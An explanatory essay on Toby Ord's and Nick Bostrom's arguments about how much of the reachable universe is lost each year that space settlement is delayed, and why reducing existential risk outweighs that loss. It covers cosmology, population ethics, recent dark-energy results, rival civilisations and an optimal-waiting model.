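# Toby Ord's "The Edges of Our Universe" and the cost of delaying expansion into space

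## Bostrom's 2003 argument about delay and lost lives

*The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, is about the physical limits to what people or their descendants could ever observe or affect in space. According to the paper, each year that a civilisation delays leaving Earth shrinks the region it could reach by about one part in 5 billion. Nick Bostrom, also an Oxford philosopher, had written about the same kind of delay in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He counted the loss in human lives and found it enormous, but still concluded that safety matters more than speed.

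Delay loses resources partly because space is expanding and, on the standard model of cosmology (ΛCDM), the expansion is accelerating. Gravity binds the Milky Way to a few dozen neighbouring galaxies, but more distant galaxies recede ever faster, and one by one they move beyond the reach of even a light signal sent from Earth. Stars also radiate energy whether or not anyone uses it, and nobody can recover light that has escaped into intergalactic space.

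Bostrom based his estimates on the burning of stars and did not use the expansion of space. They grew out of an exchange with the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković, who had tried to estimate how much usable energy is wasted while humanity delays expanding into space. Their two papers opened an online symposium of the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in June 2002, according to the editor's notice (Walker, *Practical Cosmology Symposium*, 2002). Bostrom's paper appeared in the philosophy journal *Utilitas* the following year.

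### Counting the lives

Ćirković (2002), in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance*, started with the energy radiated by the stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the loose collection of galaxy groups and clusters that includes the Milky Way. He assumed that an advanced civilisation could use a tenth of that energy for computation, at close to the thermodynamic limit of efficiency, and divided the resulting amount of computation by an estimate of the information needed to describe a human being. Bostrom reports the result as at least 10⁴⁶ potential lives lost for every century of delay, but considers it a poor lower bound because no known technology comes close to that efficiency.

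His own estimate uses only machines that engineers had at least outlined on paper. He takes the supercluster to contain about 10¹³ stars. A star surrounded by computers the size of planets, which molecular nanotechnology might one day build, could power about 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, and simulating the brain's surroundings adds little. So:

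- 10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second = 10⁵⁵ operations per second;
- 10⁵⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ simulated minds running at the same time.

If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means the loss of 10³⁸ lives. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

Bostrom offers a second count for the many readers who will doubt that a simulated brain is a person. It assumes that 10¹⁰ biological humans live around an average star, which gives 10²³ people alive at once across the supercluster. The same division by seconds puts the loss at more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) lives for every second of delay. He deliberately counted just one supercluster, although it holds only a small part of the resources within reach, because the larger the region, the less certain it is that no other civilisation will have settled it first.

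### Why the loss does not call for haste

Taken alone, these numbers support settling space as fast as possible, since settling the supercluster one second earlier would add 10²⁹ lives to history. Bostrom spells out this inference but rejects it, because those lives would also be lost if settlement never began.

Here Bostrom relies on the idea of existential risk, which he defined in *Existential Risks* (2002) as the risk of an event that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) lists three kinds besides extinction, including permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes close to the most advanced technology possible. A pause that never ended would therefore count as an existential catastrophe. A year's delay would not, because it curtails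 humanity's potential permanently but only slightly. How large a loss must be to count as drastic is open to dispute, and Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it not completely clear what the notion of existential catastrophe amounts to.

Bostrom's comparison of the two losses takes a few lines. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people today could cause or prevent would run to years or decades. From this he concludes that one percentage point less existential risk is worth a delay of over 10 million years. He does not write out the sum, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the resources would yield value at a steady rate for a period T. A delay of d years cuts the fraction d/T off the front of that period. Lowering the risk of total failure by an amount p gains the fraction p of the whole. The two balance when

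d = p × T.

If p is 1% and T is one billion years, d is 10 million years. Bostrom writes "over" 10 million because a billion years is the low end of the range for T. In the 2013 paper, he assumes the average star lasts 5 billion years, which would raise d to 50 million years, and he calls a delay of several million years "brief".

The trade-off between delay and risk doesn't depend on the size of the population. On the estimate with simulated minds, the supercluster holds 10⁴⁵ lives over a billion years. One per cent of that is 10⁴³, which is also the number lost to 10 million years of delay. On the biological estimate, which is lower by a factor of a thousand trillion, both figures are 10²⁸. The second half of the argument is therefore much more robust than the first, because someone who thinks planet-sized computers are fantasy can reject the 10³⁸ and still accept the 10 million years.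 A realistic delay would also need only a tiny gain in safety to justify it. Ten years is one part in 100 million of a billion years, so a ten-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than that.

Ćirković had drawn nearly the opposite lesson, warning that humanity might lose a substantial fraction of all the experience it could ever have if it settled space too cautiously. His own figures do not support the word "substantial", because a century is one ten-millionth of a billion years, however many lives it might have held. His better point was that a civilisation confined to a small region is more exposed to disaster than one that has spread out. Bostrom's exchange rate converts a given gain in safety into years of delay, but it does not show whether a particular delay would bring any such gain.

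Bostrom concludes that, for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", and that the instruction to maximise expected utility simplifies to "Minimize existential risk!" *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, criticises this simplification with the example of a world government that would cut the chance of extinction this century from 1% to zero but make civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times. Bostrom's maxim favours the government, although expected value falls from 99% to 95% of what civilisation would be worth if it were certain to survive without the government. This is a good objection to treating existential risk as the only thing that matters, but it does little to support the case for speed. On the assumptions above, a permanent 5% loss equals 50 million years of delay, so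 avoiding such a loss, like reducing existential risk, matters more than a few decades' head start.

### What the argument assumes about value

Bostrom has in mind a utilitarian who holds the total view. The introductory article *Population Ethics* defines this as the view that one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total well-being, which is the number of people multiplied by their average quality of life. An outcome with a hundred people at level 10 is therefore as good as one with two hundred at level 5. Under total utilitarianism, we should maximise this total, so people who would exist only if we act in certain ways also count. If they did not count, a life that never begins because settlement came late would not be a loss.

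The best-known objection to the total view is what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion: for any population of very happy people, some vastly larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. A reader who recoils from this need not dismiss Bostrom's argument. He states the conditions it needs, and they are looser than total utilitarianism:

- the future lives would be worth living, which he considers a weak assumption, since people commonly think that even present lives usually are;
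- value adds up across people, so that one person's welfare does not count for less because many others are also happy;
- value does not depend on when it occurs.

The second condition can be relaxed. If part of what makes a future good is its diversity, and diversity grows more slowly as numbers rise, the loss is still huge as long as some other significant part of the good keeps adding up. A view on which extra lives count for less and less would favour safety over speed even more strongly, because losing a small part of a very large future would remove less than that part's share of the value, while extinction would still remove all of it.

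On the third condition, Bostrom says that his claim of an enormous loss from delay would survive some discounting of the future, but he says this before he introduces existential risk. The figure of 10 million years is far more sensitive to discounting. If well-being counts for 0.1% less with each year that separates it from the present, a one-year delay reduces the future's value by 0.1% instead of a billionth, and one percentage point of risk reduction is worth about ten years of delay instead of 10 million.

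Most utilitarians reject discounting of this kind, though it has defenders. In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek argue that concern for future well-being may reasonably decline with time, partly because later generations will probably be better off and because our special obligations to people weaken as the generations pass. They also conclude that a preference for the present probably does not weaken the case for reducing existential risk. That may well be right, since extinction would harm people alive now as well as everyone later. But their conclusion concerns only the importance of safety, and discounting would still steeply reduce the number of years one should wait for a given gain in safety.

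### If only existing people count

Bostrom gives a separate verdict for those who reject the total view in favour of a person-affecting one, on which what matters is how things go for people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, failing to create happy people is no loss. *Population Ethics* cites the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Future generations get little weight, because almost any action with large effects on the future also changes who meets whom and which children they have, and so leaves hardly any particular future people better or worse off.

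Bostrom first considers the case in which nobody alive when he wrote will live long enough to benefit from space settlement. He estimates that sudden extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of some six billion people, the world population at the time. He judges this loss broadly comparable in scale to the harm from poverty, hunger and disease. In this case, reducing existential risk is one very important cause among several, and the choice between them depends on where one can do the most good.

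Bostrom doubts, however, that anyone can rule out a longer life for people now living. Researchers might learn to halt ageing, or technological progress might suddenly accelerate, and forecasters have such a poor record that he thinks it unwarranted to put the chance below about 1%. The value of a 1% chance depends on what an individual could do with astronomical resources. Today, extra money soon stops adding much happiness, and Bostrom remarks that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money. But advanced technology might let people extend their lives and enlarge their minds almost without limit, and the benefits of doing so may not diminish in the same way. If they do not, even a small chance of living to see settlement has a huge expected value for people alive now.

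Speed matters more on the person-affecting view, because people alive today, who are dying of old age, have to survive until humanity settles the supercluster. A century's delay would lose the total utilitarian one ten-millionth of a billion-year future, but it would lose the person-affecting utilitarian nearly everything, since almost no one now alive would live to the end of it. Person-affecting utilitarians therefore have to weigh deaths from ageing against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone, a trade-off that Bostrom (2026) later modelled for AI in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In the abstract of the 2003 paper, he calls their conclusion "a modified version" of the total utilitarian's, which understates the difference. Total utilitarians should always choose safety when it conflicts with speed, whereas on the person-affecting view the answer depends on the numbers.

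### Two uses of "astronomical waste"

Bostrom coined the phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss from delay, as his subtitle, *The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development*, shows. Many writers now use it for the loss from extinction. The topic page *Astronomical waste* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, includes examples. Carl Shulman wrote in 2012 of the astronomical waste if an asteroid made humanity extinct, and Siebe Rozendal wrote in 2019 that extinction would be an "astronomical waste". Nick Beckstead's *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste* (2014) likewise presents the standard argument of that name as a case for shaping the long-term future, and delay plays no part in the argument's conclusion.

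The shift in meaning is understandable, because the paper's practical advice is about existential risk and the same method of counting works for losses from both delay and extinction. In 2013 Bostrom used it to estimate that extinction would forfeit 10⁵² lives of ordinary length across the accessible universe. But if the future would last a billion years, extinction would forfeit a billion times as much as a year's delay. A suggestion on the EA Forum page is to use "astronomical stakes" for what extinction puts in danger and keep "astronomical waste" for its original meaning, the loss from delay. Ord's figure of one part in 5 billion corresponds only to that loss.

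## How Ord calculates the yearly loss

Ord posted *The Edges of Our Universe* as a preprint in April 2021 and revised it in May. The 45-page paper discusses delay only in a short passage headed "Time of departure". Ord (2020) had already put the loss at "about one part in five billion" a year in *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, and rejected the idea that humanity should therefore rush. *The Edges of Our Universe* supplies the physics needed to derive the number.

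### The affectable universe

Cosmologists describe the expansion of space with a scale factor, a(t), the size of space at time t relative to today. It equals 1 now and will equal 2 when the distances between far-off galaxies have doubled. Dividing a distance at time t by a(t) gives the comoving distance. Measured this way, distant galaxies stay in roughly fixed positions as space expands. The distances below are comoving.

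Light travels through space at one light year per year, but once space has doubled in size, a year's travel covers only half a comoving light year. In general, it covers 1/a(t) comoving light years, where a(t) is the scale of space relative to today. In the standard ΛCDM model, expansion eventually becomes exponential, with distances doubling about every 12 billion years. The comoving distance light covers each year then halves over the same period, and like the series 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, these distances have a finite sum. A beam that leaves Earth today can therefore travel forever without getting past a certain comoving distance.

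Ord calls the region within that distance the affectable universe. It contains every place that something leaving Earth now, at up to the speed of light, could ever reach. Its radius is

rₐ(t) = D − d(t),

where d(t) is the distance light could have travelled between the Big Bang and time t, and D is the total distance it could travel in all of time. In symbols, d(t) = c∫dt′/a(t′), taken from the Big Bang to t, and D is the limit as t goes to infinity. No simple formula gives a(t), so Ord works out the values numerically in a spreadsheet, assuming that dark energy makes up 69.2% of the universe's energy today and matter nearly all the rest. He finds that D is 62.9 billion light years and that d is now 46.4 billion, which leaves 16.5 billion for the radius of the affectable universe.

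The 46.4 billion light years are also the radius of the observable universe, because the farthest places anyone can see are those whose light has been travelling since the Big Bang. Most of what astronomers can see is already out of reach. As the observable universe grows, the affectable universe shrinks by the same distance.

In *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* (2005), Heyl calculated that a rocket could get as far as a galaxy with a redshift of 1.7 in a universe with constant dark energy. Redshift measures how much the expansion of the universe has stretched a galaxy's light on its way here. Ord's limit is close to this earlier result, at a redshift of 1.8.

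The affectable universe is slightly larger than the Hubble volume, and people often confuse the two. The Hubble volume is a sphere 14.4 billion light years in radius, beyond which galaxies recede faster than light. Light sent now will eventually reach some galaxies that are receding faster than light today, because the expansion of space between Earth and the light carries the light outward too.

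### From one light year to one part in 5 billion

Ord gives the yearly loss without writing out the arithmetic, which is short. Because a = 1 today, the radius is now shrinking by one light year per year. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so a tiny proportional change in the radius produces three times that change in the volume:

3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) ≈ 1 ÷ 5.5 billion.

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion.

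Counting galaxies gives the same answer. In a year the affectable universe loses an outer shell one light year thick. The shell's volume is 4π × (16.5 billion)², or about 3.4 × 10²¹ cubic light years, equal to about 3,400 cubes a million light years on each side. Ord assumes 0.0009 galaxies per cube, so the shell contains about 3 galaxies. At the same density the whole sphere contains about 17 billion, so the yearly loss is again about one in 5.5 billion. (Ord gets 17.5 billion and rounds it to 20 billion because the density is so uncertain.) If astronomers found many more faint galaxies, the yearly loss and the total would rise by the same factor, so the proportion would not change.

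Three galaxies a year is an average, because gravity binds galaxies into groups and clusters that pass out of reach together. Ord points out that this rate amounts to thousands of stars every second, and he cites Bostrom's count of lost lives as a vivid way to make the same point.

The first galaxies to pass out of reach are the most distant ones, which a ship would take longest to reach. Ord calculates that travellers at the speed of light could get to half of the affectable galaxies within 30 billion years, 90% within 60 billion and 99% within 100 billion. A delay of about 50 million years puts the outermost 1% out of reach, and travellers would not have arrived there for 100 billion years. By then many of today's stars will have burnt out, and dim red dwarfs may make up a much larger share of those left. These galaxies are therefore probably worth less than the average one to a civilisation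 that runs on starlight.

### Longer delays and slower ships

Ord lists the losses for delays of up to 150 billion years. The right-hand column below shows the same losses, recalculated from his formula and parameters with less rounding.

| Delay | Share of galaxies lost, according to Ord | Direct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.018% |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 0.18% |
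| 100 million years | 2% | 1.8% |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 17% |
| 10 billion years | 80% | 83% |
| 150 billion years | 99.9999997% | all but the Local Group |

The rounding matters most at a billion years. In that time light covers about 0.97 billion comoving light years, so the radius falls to 15.5 billion light years, or 94% of its present length. The volume falls to 0.94 cubed, or 83% of its present size, so the loss is 17% rather than 20%.

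Ord calculates the entry for 150 billion years differently. By then the radius will have shrunk to about 6 million light years, and at the average density a sphere that size would contain roughly one galaxy. But the Local Group, made up of the Milky Way and the neighbours gravitationally bound to it, has 55 galaxies, and these stay within reach however long a civilisation waits. To get his percentage, Ord subtracts these 55 from 20 billion. He calls the time before this point the era of connection and the time after it the era of isolation.

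For any delay that people now alive could cause, the loss grows in proportion to the length of the delay. The loss is about 2 parts in a billion for a decade and about 2 parts in 100 million for a century.

These shares assume travel at the speed of light, which no ship could reach, but they hardly change for slower ships. A ship that keeps up a constant fraction f of light speed gets f times as far as light would, whenever it leaves. The volume within its reach is f³ times as large both before and after the delay, so the factor cancels out of the proportion. At a tenth of light speed, a civilisation could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies, or about 20 million. It would lose one about every 300 years instead of three a year, but the proportional loss each year would still be about one part in 5 billion.

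The argument assumes that galaxies are spread evenly, which is roughly true only over distances of about 300 million light years or more. A ship must travel at about 2% of light speed to get that far, so below this speed the result depends on how galaxies are arranged near the Milky Way. Below about 0.2%, a ship might not escape the Milky Way, and its builders would then lose nothing to the expansion of the universe. A slow civilisation also becomes isolated sooner. At 2% of light speed, it could no longer leave the Local Group after about 80 billion years.

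A ship coasting between galaxies gradually slows relative to the galaxies it passes because space is expanding. To keep a constant speed, it would have to fire its engines continuously or stop often to refuel and accelerate again. Ord thinks a journey in many short stages would come close enough to constant speed for his calculation to hold. A ship that relied on expansion to slow it down before arrival would save fuel but might lose as much as half its range.

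### Starlight and the age of the universe

Ord's figure leaves out the wasted starlight that Bostrom counted. Ord argues that this loss could be insignificant, because stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light. Matter spiralling into a black hole radiates 5.7% of its mass, so a civilisation able to exploit that process would lose relatively little by wasting starlight. Without such technology, the wasted starlight has to be added to Ord's figure. If an average star lasts 5 billion years, as Bostrom assumed in 2013, the yearly loss grows by about one part in 5 billion, which doubles it but leaves it at the same order of magnitude.

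In an April 2013 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated how much value is lost with each year of delay, without modelling any particular process. According to the EA Forum page on astronomical waste, he argued that because the universe has existed for about 10 billion years, one should not expect cosmic processes to destroy more than about one part in 10 billion of its value per year. A process that destroyed one part in 100 million each year would have left almost nothing by now. The argument applies to the burning of stars as well as the expansion of space, and it does not depend on a theory of dark energy.

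Ord's figure is nearly twice Christiano's upper limit, and Ord's formula shows why the loss can exceed that limit. The affectable universe had a radius of 62.9 billion light years at the Big Bang and has a radius of 16.5 billion today, so only (16.5 ÷ 62.9)³, or 1.8%, of the original volume remains. Expansion put the other 98% out of reach before anyone could set off, at an average rate of about one part in 3.4 billion per year. Christiano's reasoning gives the right order of magnitude, but the loss can be a few times larger than his figure.

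### If dark energy is changing

Everything in Ord's derivation depends on ΛCDM, in which the density of dark energy never changes. Ord considers what would follow if this were wrong, using a parameter w, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. Ordinary matter has w = 0, and constant dark energy has w = −1. He distinguishes three alternatives:

- If w is below −1, expansion becomes faster than exponential. The scale factor reaches infinity at a definite date, and before then expansion tears apart galaxies, planets and even atoms. Cosmologists call this the Big Rip. A civilisation would have less time and might have to be less patient.
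- If w is between −1 and −1/3, expansion keeps accelerating and only a finite number of galaxies are affectable. The results are roughly the same as under ΛCDM.
- If w is between −1/3 and 0, expansion slows down and a traveller could eventually reach any galaxy. Ord doubts that this would bring infinite resources, because most matter may decay before anyone arrives, and because an expanding civilisation would sooner or later meet others.

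The dividing line at −1/3 comes from the sum used to calculate D. A fluid's density falls as a to the power −3(1 + w). When such a fluid dominates the universe, the total distance light can still travel is finite only if w is below −1/3. *The Adventures of the Rocketeer* (2009), a study of accelerated travel through expanding space, gives the same condition.

The yearly loss is not very sensitive to w near −1. In every model the radius now shrinks by one light year a year, because a = 1 today by definition, so the proportion lost depends only on the length of the radius. When Ord wrote, the best estimates put w within about 10% of −1. Repeating his calculation with w fixed at −0.9 gives a radius of about 19.5 billion light years and a yearly loss of one part in 6.5 billion. With w fixed at −1.1, the radius is about 14.3 billion light years, the yearly loss is one part in 4.8 billion, and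 the Big Rip is more than 100 billion years away.

Since then, evidence has grown that w may be changing. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) is mapping almost 50 million galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left a characteristic spacing between galaxies, which astronomers use as a ruler to trace how space has expanded. The DESI team fits the results with the formula w(a) = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a), in which w₀ is the present value and wₐ describes the change over time. *DESI DR2 Results II* (2025) combined three years of data with measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Changing dark energy fitted these data better than ΛCDM at 3.1σ, a discrepancy that chance alone would produce about once in 500 trials. When the team added distances to exploding stars (supernovae), the significance was as high as 4.2σ, depending on the supernova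 catalogue used. Physicists usually require 5σ to claim a discovery. In all the combinations of data, dark energy appeared to be weakening today.

Papers published in 2026 have not settled whether dark energy changes over time. *A Unified Tracer Analysis of DESI DR2 Baryon Acoustic Oscillations* (2026) regrouped the galaxies and still found a preference for changing dark energy of 3.2σ to 3.4σ. *Supernovae Unite* (Tucker, 2026) merged two large catalogues into one of 2,884 supernovae and found a preference of 3.3σ, with w₀ = −0.861 and wₐ = −0.60. A Bayesian comparison of the same models, which penalises the extra flexibility of changing dark energy, showed only a weak preference for it. According to *SPT-3G D1* (2026), an analysis of South Pole Telescope data, two of the three main supernova catalogues now give less than 3σ.

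The check that most weakens the case for changing dark energy is *Model Predictive Scoring Shows Specific BAO Observations (not SNIa) Drives w₀wₐ Tension* (2026), which tested how well each model predicted data left out of the fit. Within the galaxy data, all the support for changing dark energy came from one group of galaxies in one range of distances, and supernovae alone gave very little support. An effect that depends so heavily on one data point could still be a fluke or an error.

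Cosmologists remain divided over the DESI result. In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, who is "very convinced" by it, and George Efstathiou of Cambridge, who is confident that the DESI team's interpretation is wrong. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of a separate project, the Dark Energy Survey, also don't quite fit ΛCDM. In 2025, a team at Yonsei University in Seoul suggested that expansion is not accelerating at all, but Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) disputes this.

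If the DESI result is right, Ord's figure is probably too high. With w fixed at Tucker's present value of −0.861, the radius of the affectable universe would be about 21 billion light years and the yearly loss about one part in 7 billion. If w instead keeps changing as the formula implies, it will rise above −1/3 once space is about 1.9 times its present size, roughly 10 billion years from now. Dark energy would then fade away, expansion would slow, and the affectable universe would have no edge. A civilisation that started late would arrive everywhere later, but expansion would not put any galaxy out of its reach.

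That forecast deserves little weight, because the formula is a convenient summary of past expansion and isn't derived from a theory of what dark energy is. *DESI Dark Secrets* (2025) notes that the formula gives w large positive values in the far future, which the paper considers odd, and explores physical models that match the observed expansion without producing such values.

Fading dark energy could also lead the universe to collapse. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, fitted the data with a model in which dark energy is a field that changes over time. They found a 93.8% preference for a future in which its energy density becomes negative, which might eventually make the universe contract. That percentage holds only within their model, and Schilling describes a collapse as a remote possibility in the distant future. A collapse would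 give every civilisation a deadline and so could increase the loss from delay. However, the yearly loss of reachable space would be ten times Ord's figure only if the affectable universe had a radius of just 1.65 billion light years and the universe ended within about 2 billion years.

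## When a tiny proportional loss is a small cost

Having worked out the yearly loss, Ord asks whether it gives a civilisation cause to rush, and answers "Not really." That answer needs four premises:

1. What counts is the share of the reachable universe that a delay forfeits, and not the number of galaxies.
2. Value grows in step with the resources a civilisation reaches.
3. Waiting costs nothing else of importance.
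4. Waiting improves something, such as the chance of success.

The weakest claim is that waiting has no other downside, because the dangers a civilisation faces in the meantime probably matter far more than the galaxies it loses.

### Why the share counts

Three galaxies a year sounds like a reason to hurry. On Ord's estimate of the number of stars within reach, they contain at least 150 billion. But suppose that everything now within reach is worth V, and that a civilisation leaving today has a chance p of success. Leaving today is then worth pV in expectation. Waiting a year shrinks V by the fraction λ, which is about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ (one part in 5.5 billion), and may raise the chance of success to p′. Waiting is better if

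p′ × (1 − λ) × V > p × V.

V cancels, so the size of the universe doesn't affect this trade-off, just as the number of lives didn't affect Bostrom's. An extra one-in-5.5-billion chance of reaching all 17 billion galaxies is also worth about three galaxies.

V does not cancel if the benefit of waiting is a fixed amount. If a year's delay made everyone now alive a little happier and changed nothing afterwards, a total utilitarian would have to refuse it, because the lost stars could have supported more than 10²¹ people at a time, at Bostrom's figure of 10 billion people per star. The loss is small only compared with other things that affect the whole future.

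Ord writes that delaying expansion by a year is worth it if the delay improves the speed of spacecraft, the chance of surviving until launch, or the quality of what the civilisation achieves in each galaxy by 1 part in 5 billion.

An even smaller gain in speed, one part in 16.5 billion, would be enough, because volume grows with the cube of speed. For a ship at half the speed of light, this is about 9 millimetres per second. A ship 0.1% faster makes up for a delay of about 16 million years. However, a civilisation might not have to stay at home to develop faster ships, since it could settle nearby stars first, use their resources for research, and launch the faster ships from there.

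Ord's figure justifies a longer delay for a better chance of survival than the 10 million years per percentage point in Bostrom's 2003 paper. Using Ord's figure, raising the chance of success from 99% to 100% justifies a delay of about 55 million years. A percentage point is a larger proportional gain when the initial chance is lower, so an increase from 50% to 51% justifies a delay of about 110 million years, and an increase from 10% to 11% justifies roughly 500 million.

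### Whether value keeps pace with resources

Nobody knows how much better a larger civilisation would be. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord treats the value of the future as the area under a curve of the value humanity produces at each moment, so a future that lasts a thousand times as long is a thousand times as good, other things being equal. He is much less sure about size, and says that having more people or planets at one time may or may not matter a great deal.

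This uncertainty mostly strengthens the case for patience, since diminishing returns favour safety over speed whether they apply to galaxies or to lives. The proportional loss from delay is the same if a civilisation cares only about places it can return from. These places lie in a sphere of about 2 billion galaxies, which has half the radius of the affectable universe and shrinks half as fast, by half a light year per year.

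The share would badly understate the loss if value kept growing exponentially until a fixed end date. With growth of 1% a year, starting a year late would cost about 1% of the total value, because the civilisation would miss its final year, when it would have produced the most. In his summary of *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord accepts that bringing progress forward could then compete with reducing existential risk, but he thinks such growth is unlikely over the very long run. There is a physical reason to agree with him, since the volume occupied by a civilisation that spreads at a limited speed can grow no faster than the cube of time.

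### What else a civilisation loses by waiting

Wasted starlight roughly doubles the yearly loss if a civilisation has no better source of energy, but adds only about 2% if black holes can supply energy as efficiently as Ord suggests.

Rival civilisations could raise the loss further. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, models two civilisations that spread through space at the same speed, with each galaxy going to whichever arrives first. Suppose people on Earth see a rival 3 billion light years away starting to expand, and set out at once. The rival's head start is the time its light took to reach Earth. According to Olson's formulas, the people from Earth end up with about 35% of the volume they would have had without a rival if ships travel at half the speed of light, and about 6% if they travel at 90%. Faster ships help both sides,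 but beyond a certain speed they help the rival more.

Each further year of waiting would then cause a larger proportional loss than Ord's figure. The same formulas give a loss of one part in 2.2 billion at half the speed of light and one part in 320 million at 90%.

The economist Robin Hanson and his colleagues argue in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) that such rivals probably exist. The paper explains humans' surprisingly early appearance in the history of the universe by proposing that "grabby" civilisations, which expand fast and visibly change the space they occupy, will soon fill the universe, so any species like ours had to appear before then. In his blog post *What Is At Stake?*, Hanson expects humanity's descendants to meet aliens in about a billion years, give or take a factor of ten.

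If two civilisations are going to meet in T years and one starts a year late, the border between them moves by half a year's travel. The latecomer's territory shrinks by one part in 2T in radius and three parts in 2T in volume. If the meeting is a billion years away, the loss of volume is one part in 670 million, about eight times Ord's figure. The loss would reach one part in a million only if the meeting were 1.5 million years away, which would require the aliens to be very close by cosmic standards.

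Hanson's date depends on his explanation of why humans are early, and other estimates of how common civilisations are vary enormously. Olson and Ord (2021) allow the rate at which species like ours appear to be anything from 10¹⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per billion years in a cube a billion light years on each side. At the low end of that range, humanity is alone. An empty sky is limited evidence that we are alone, because a civilisation spreading at half the speed of light becomes visible only once it has come halfway to Earth, as Ord points out. One spreading at close to the speed of light would become visible only shortly before it arrived.

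Discounting well-being at 0.1% a year, as in the earlier example, adds 5.5 million times λ to the yearly loss, which is much more than rivals add. But at that rate, a galaxy that settlers reach in a billion years is worth practically nothing today. People who discount the future therefore have a reason to hurry that doesn't depend on the loss of distant galaxies.

Ord rejects this kind of discounting. He accepts that economists are right to discount money, partly because later recipients will probably be richer and gain less from each dollar, but this doesn't apply to well-being. He also cites survey evidence that people are roughly indifferent to when somebody else receives a benefit. People also commonly discount later benefits because humanity may not survive to enjoy them, but Ord thinks the calculation should include this as an explicit risk.

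The background risk is the yearly chance of existential catastrophe from causes other than the step a civilisation is delaying. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimate an upper limit for the natural part of this risk. If the yearly risk is a constant μ, a species has a chance of e^(−μt) of surviving t years. *Homo sapiens* has survived at least 200,000 years. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be one in a million, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a risk that high almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be 10%. If we count instead from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago, the yearly risk that gives a 10% chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000.

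Only a species that has survived for a long time can do this calculation, which could bias the result. The paper tests several models of this bias, and in the simplest one the ceilings rise by less than a factor of two. The ceilings would not hold if scientific observers could appear only after a fixed period of nearly 200,000 years, which the paper considers implausible.

| Reason for loss | Share of value lost per year of delay |
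|---|---|
| Expansion of space | 1 in 5.5 billion |
| Wasted starlight, if there is no better energy source | 1 in 5 billion |
| Expansion plus a visible rival 3 billion light years away | 1 in 2.2 billion to 1 in 320 million |
| Meeting rivals in a billion years | 1 in 670 million |
| Natural extinction, upper bounds | 1 in 870,000 to 1 in 14,000 |
| Discounting at 0.1% a year | 1 in 1,000 |

Even the lowest upper bound on the annual risk of natural extinction is about 6,000 times λ, the annual proportional loss to cosmic expansion. The true risk may be well below that bound, but even a very small risk would match λ. The 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* describes the asteroid that struck 66 million years ago, the leading candidate for the cause of that period's mass extinction. If such an impact happens about once every 66 million years and has a 1.2% chance of wiping out humanity,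 the expected annual loss from these impacts alone is about equal to λ. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics add to the risk, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that a long record of survival doesn't show we are safe from dangers our ancestors never faced.

Background risk counts against delaying a step only to the extent that taking the step would remove that risk. Settling other stars might remove much of it, as Ćirković pointed out. If the danger followed the settlers, leaving earlier would not reduce it.

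### How long to wait

Most steps that would end the background risk carry some risk of their own. Here q(t) is the chance that the step causes an existential catastrophe if a civilisation takes it after t years, and h is the yearly background risk. Binder's 2021 model of when to deploy superintelligent AI weighs deployment risk, which falls over time, against background risk. The rule below extends that model by adding the galaxies lost to delay. For simplicity, it assumes that a successful step removes the background risk entirely.

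A civilisation that waits t years has a chance of e^(−ht) of surviving until then. It then has a chance of 1 − q(t) of getting through the step, and a fraction e^(−λt) of the original resources is still within reach. The expected value of waiting, as a share of the maximum, is therefore

W(t) = e^(−(h + λ)t) × (1 − q(t)).

Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives the point at which waiting stops paying:

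−q′ / (1 − q) = h + λ.

Here q′ is the rate of change of q and is negative while the step is getting safer. The left side is the proportional gain in the chance of success from waiting a little longer, and the right side is the proportional loss from that wait. The civilisation should wait as long as the left side is larger.

Suppose the step has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe today, and safety work halves this chance every decade.

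| Background risk per year | Best wait | Risk of the step by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 28 years | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 61 years | 0.14% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 126 years | 1 in 60,000 |
| None | 250 years | 1 in 380 million |

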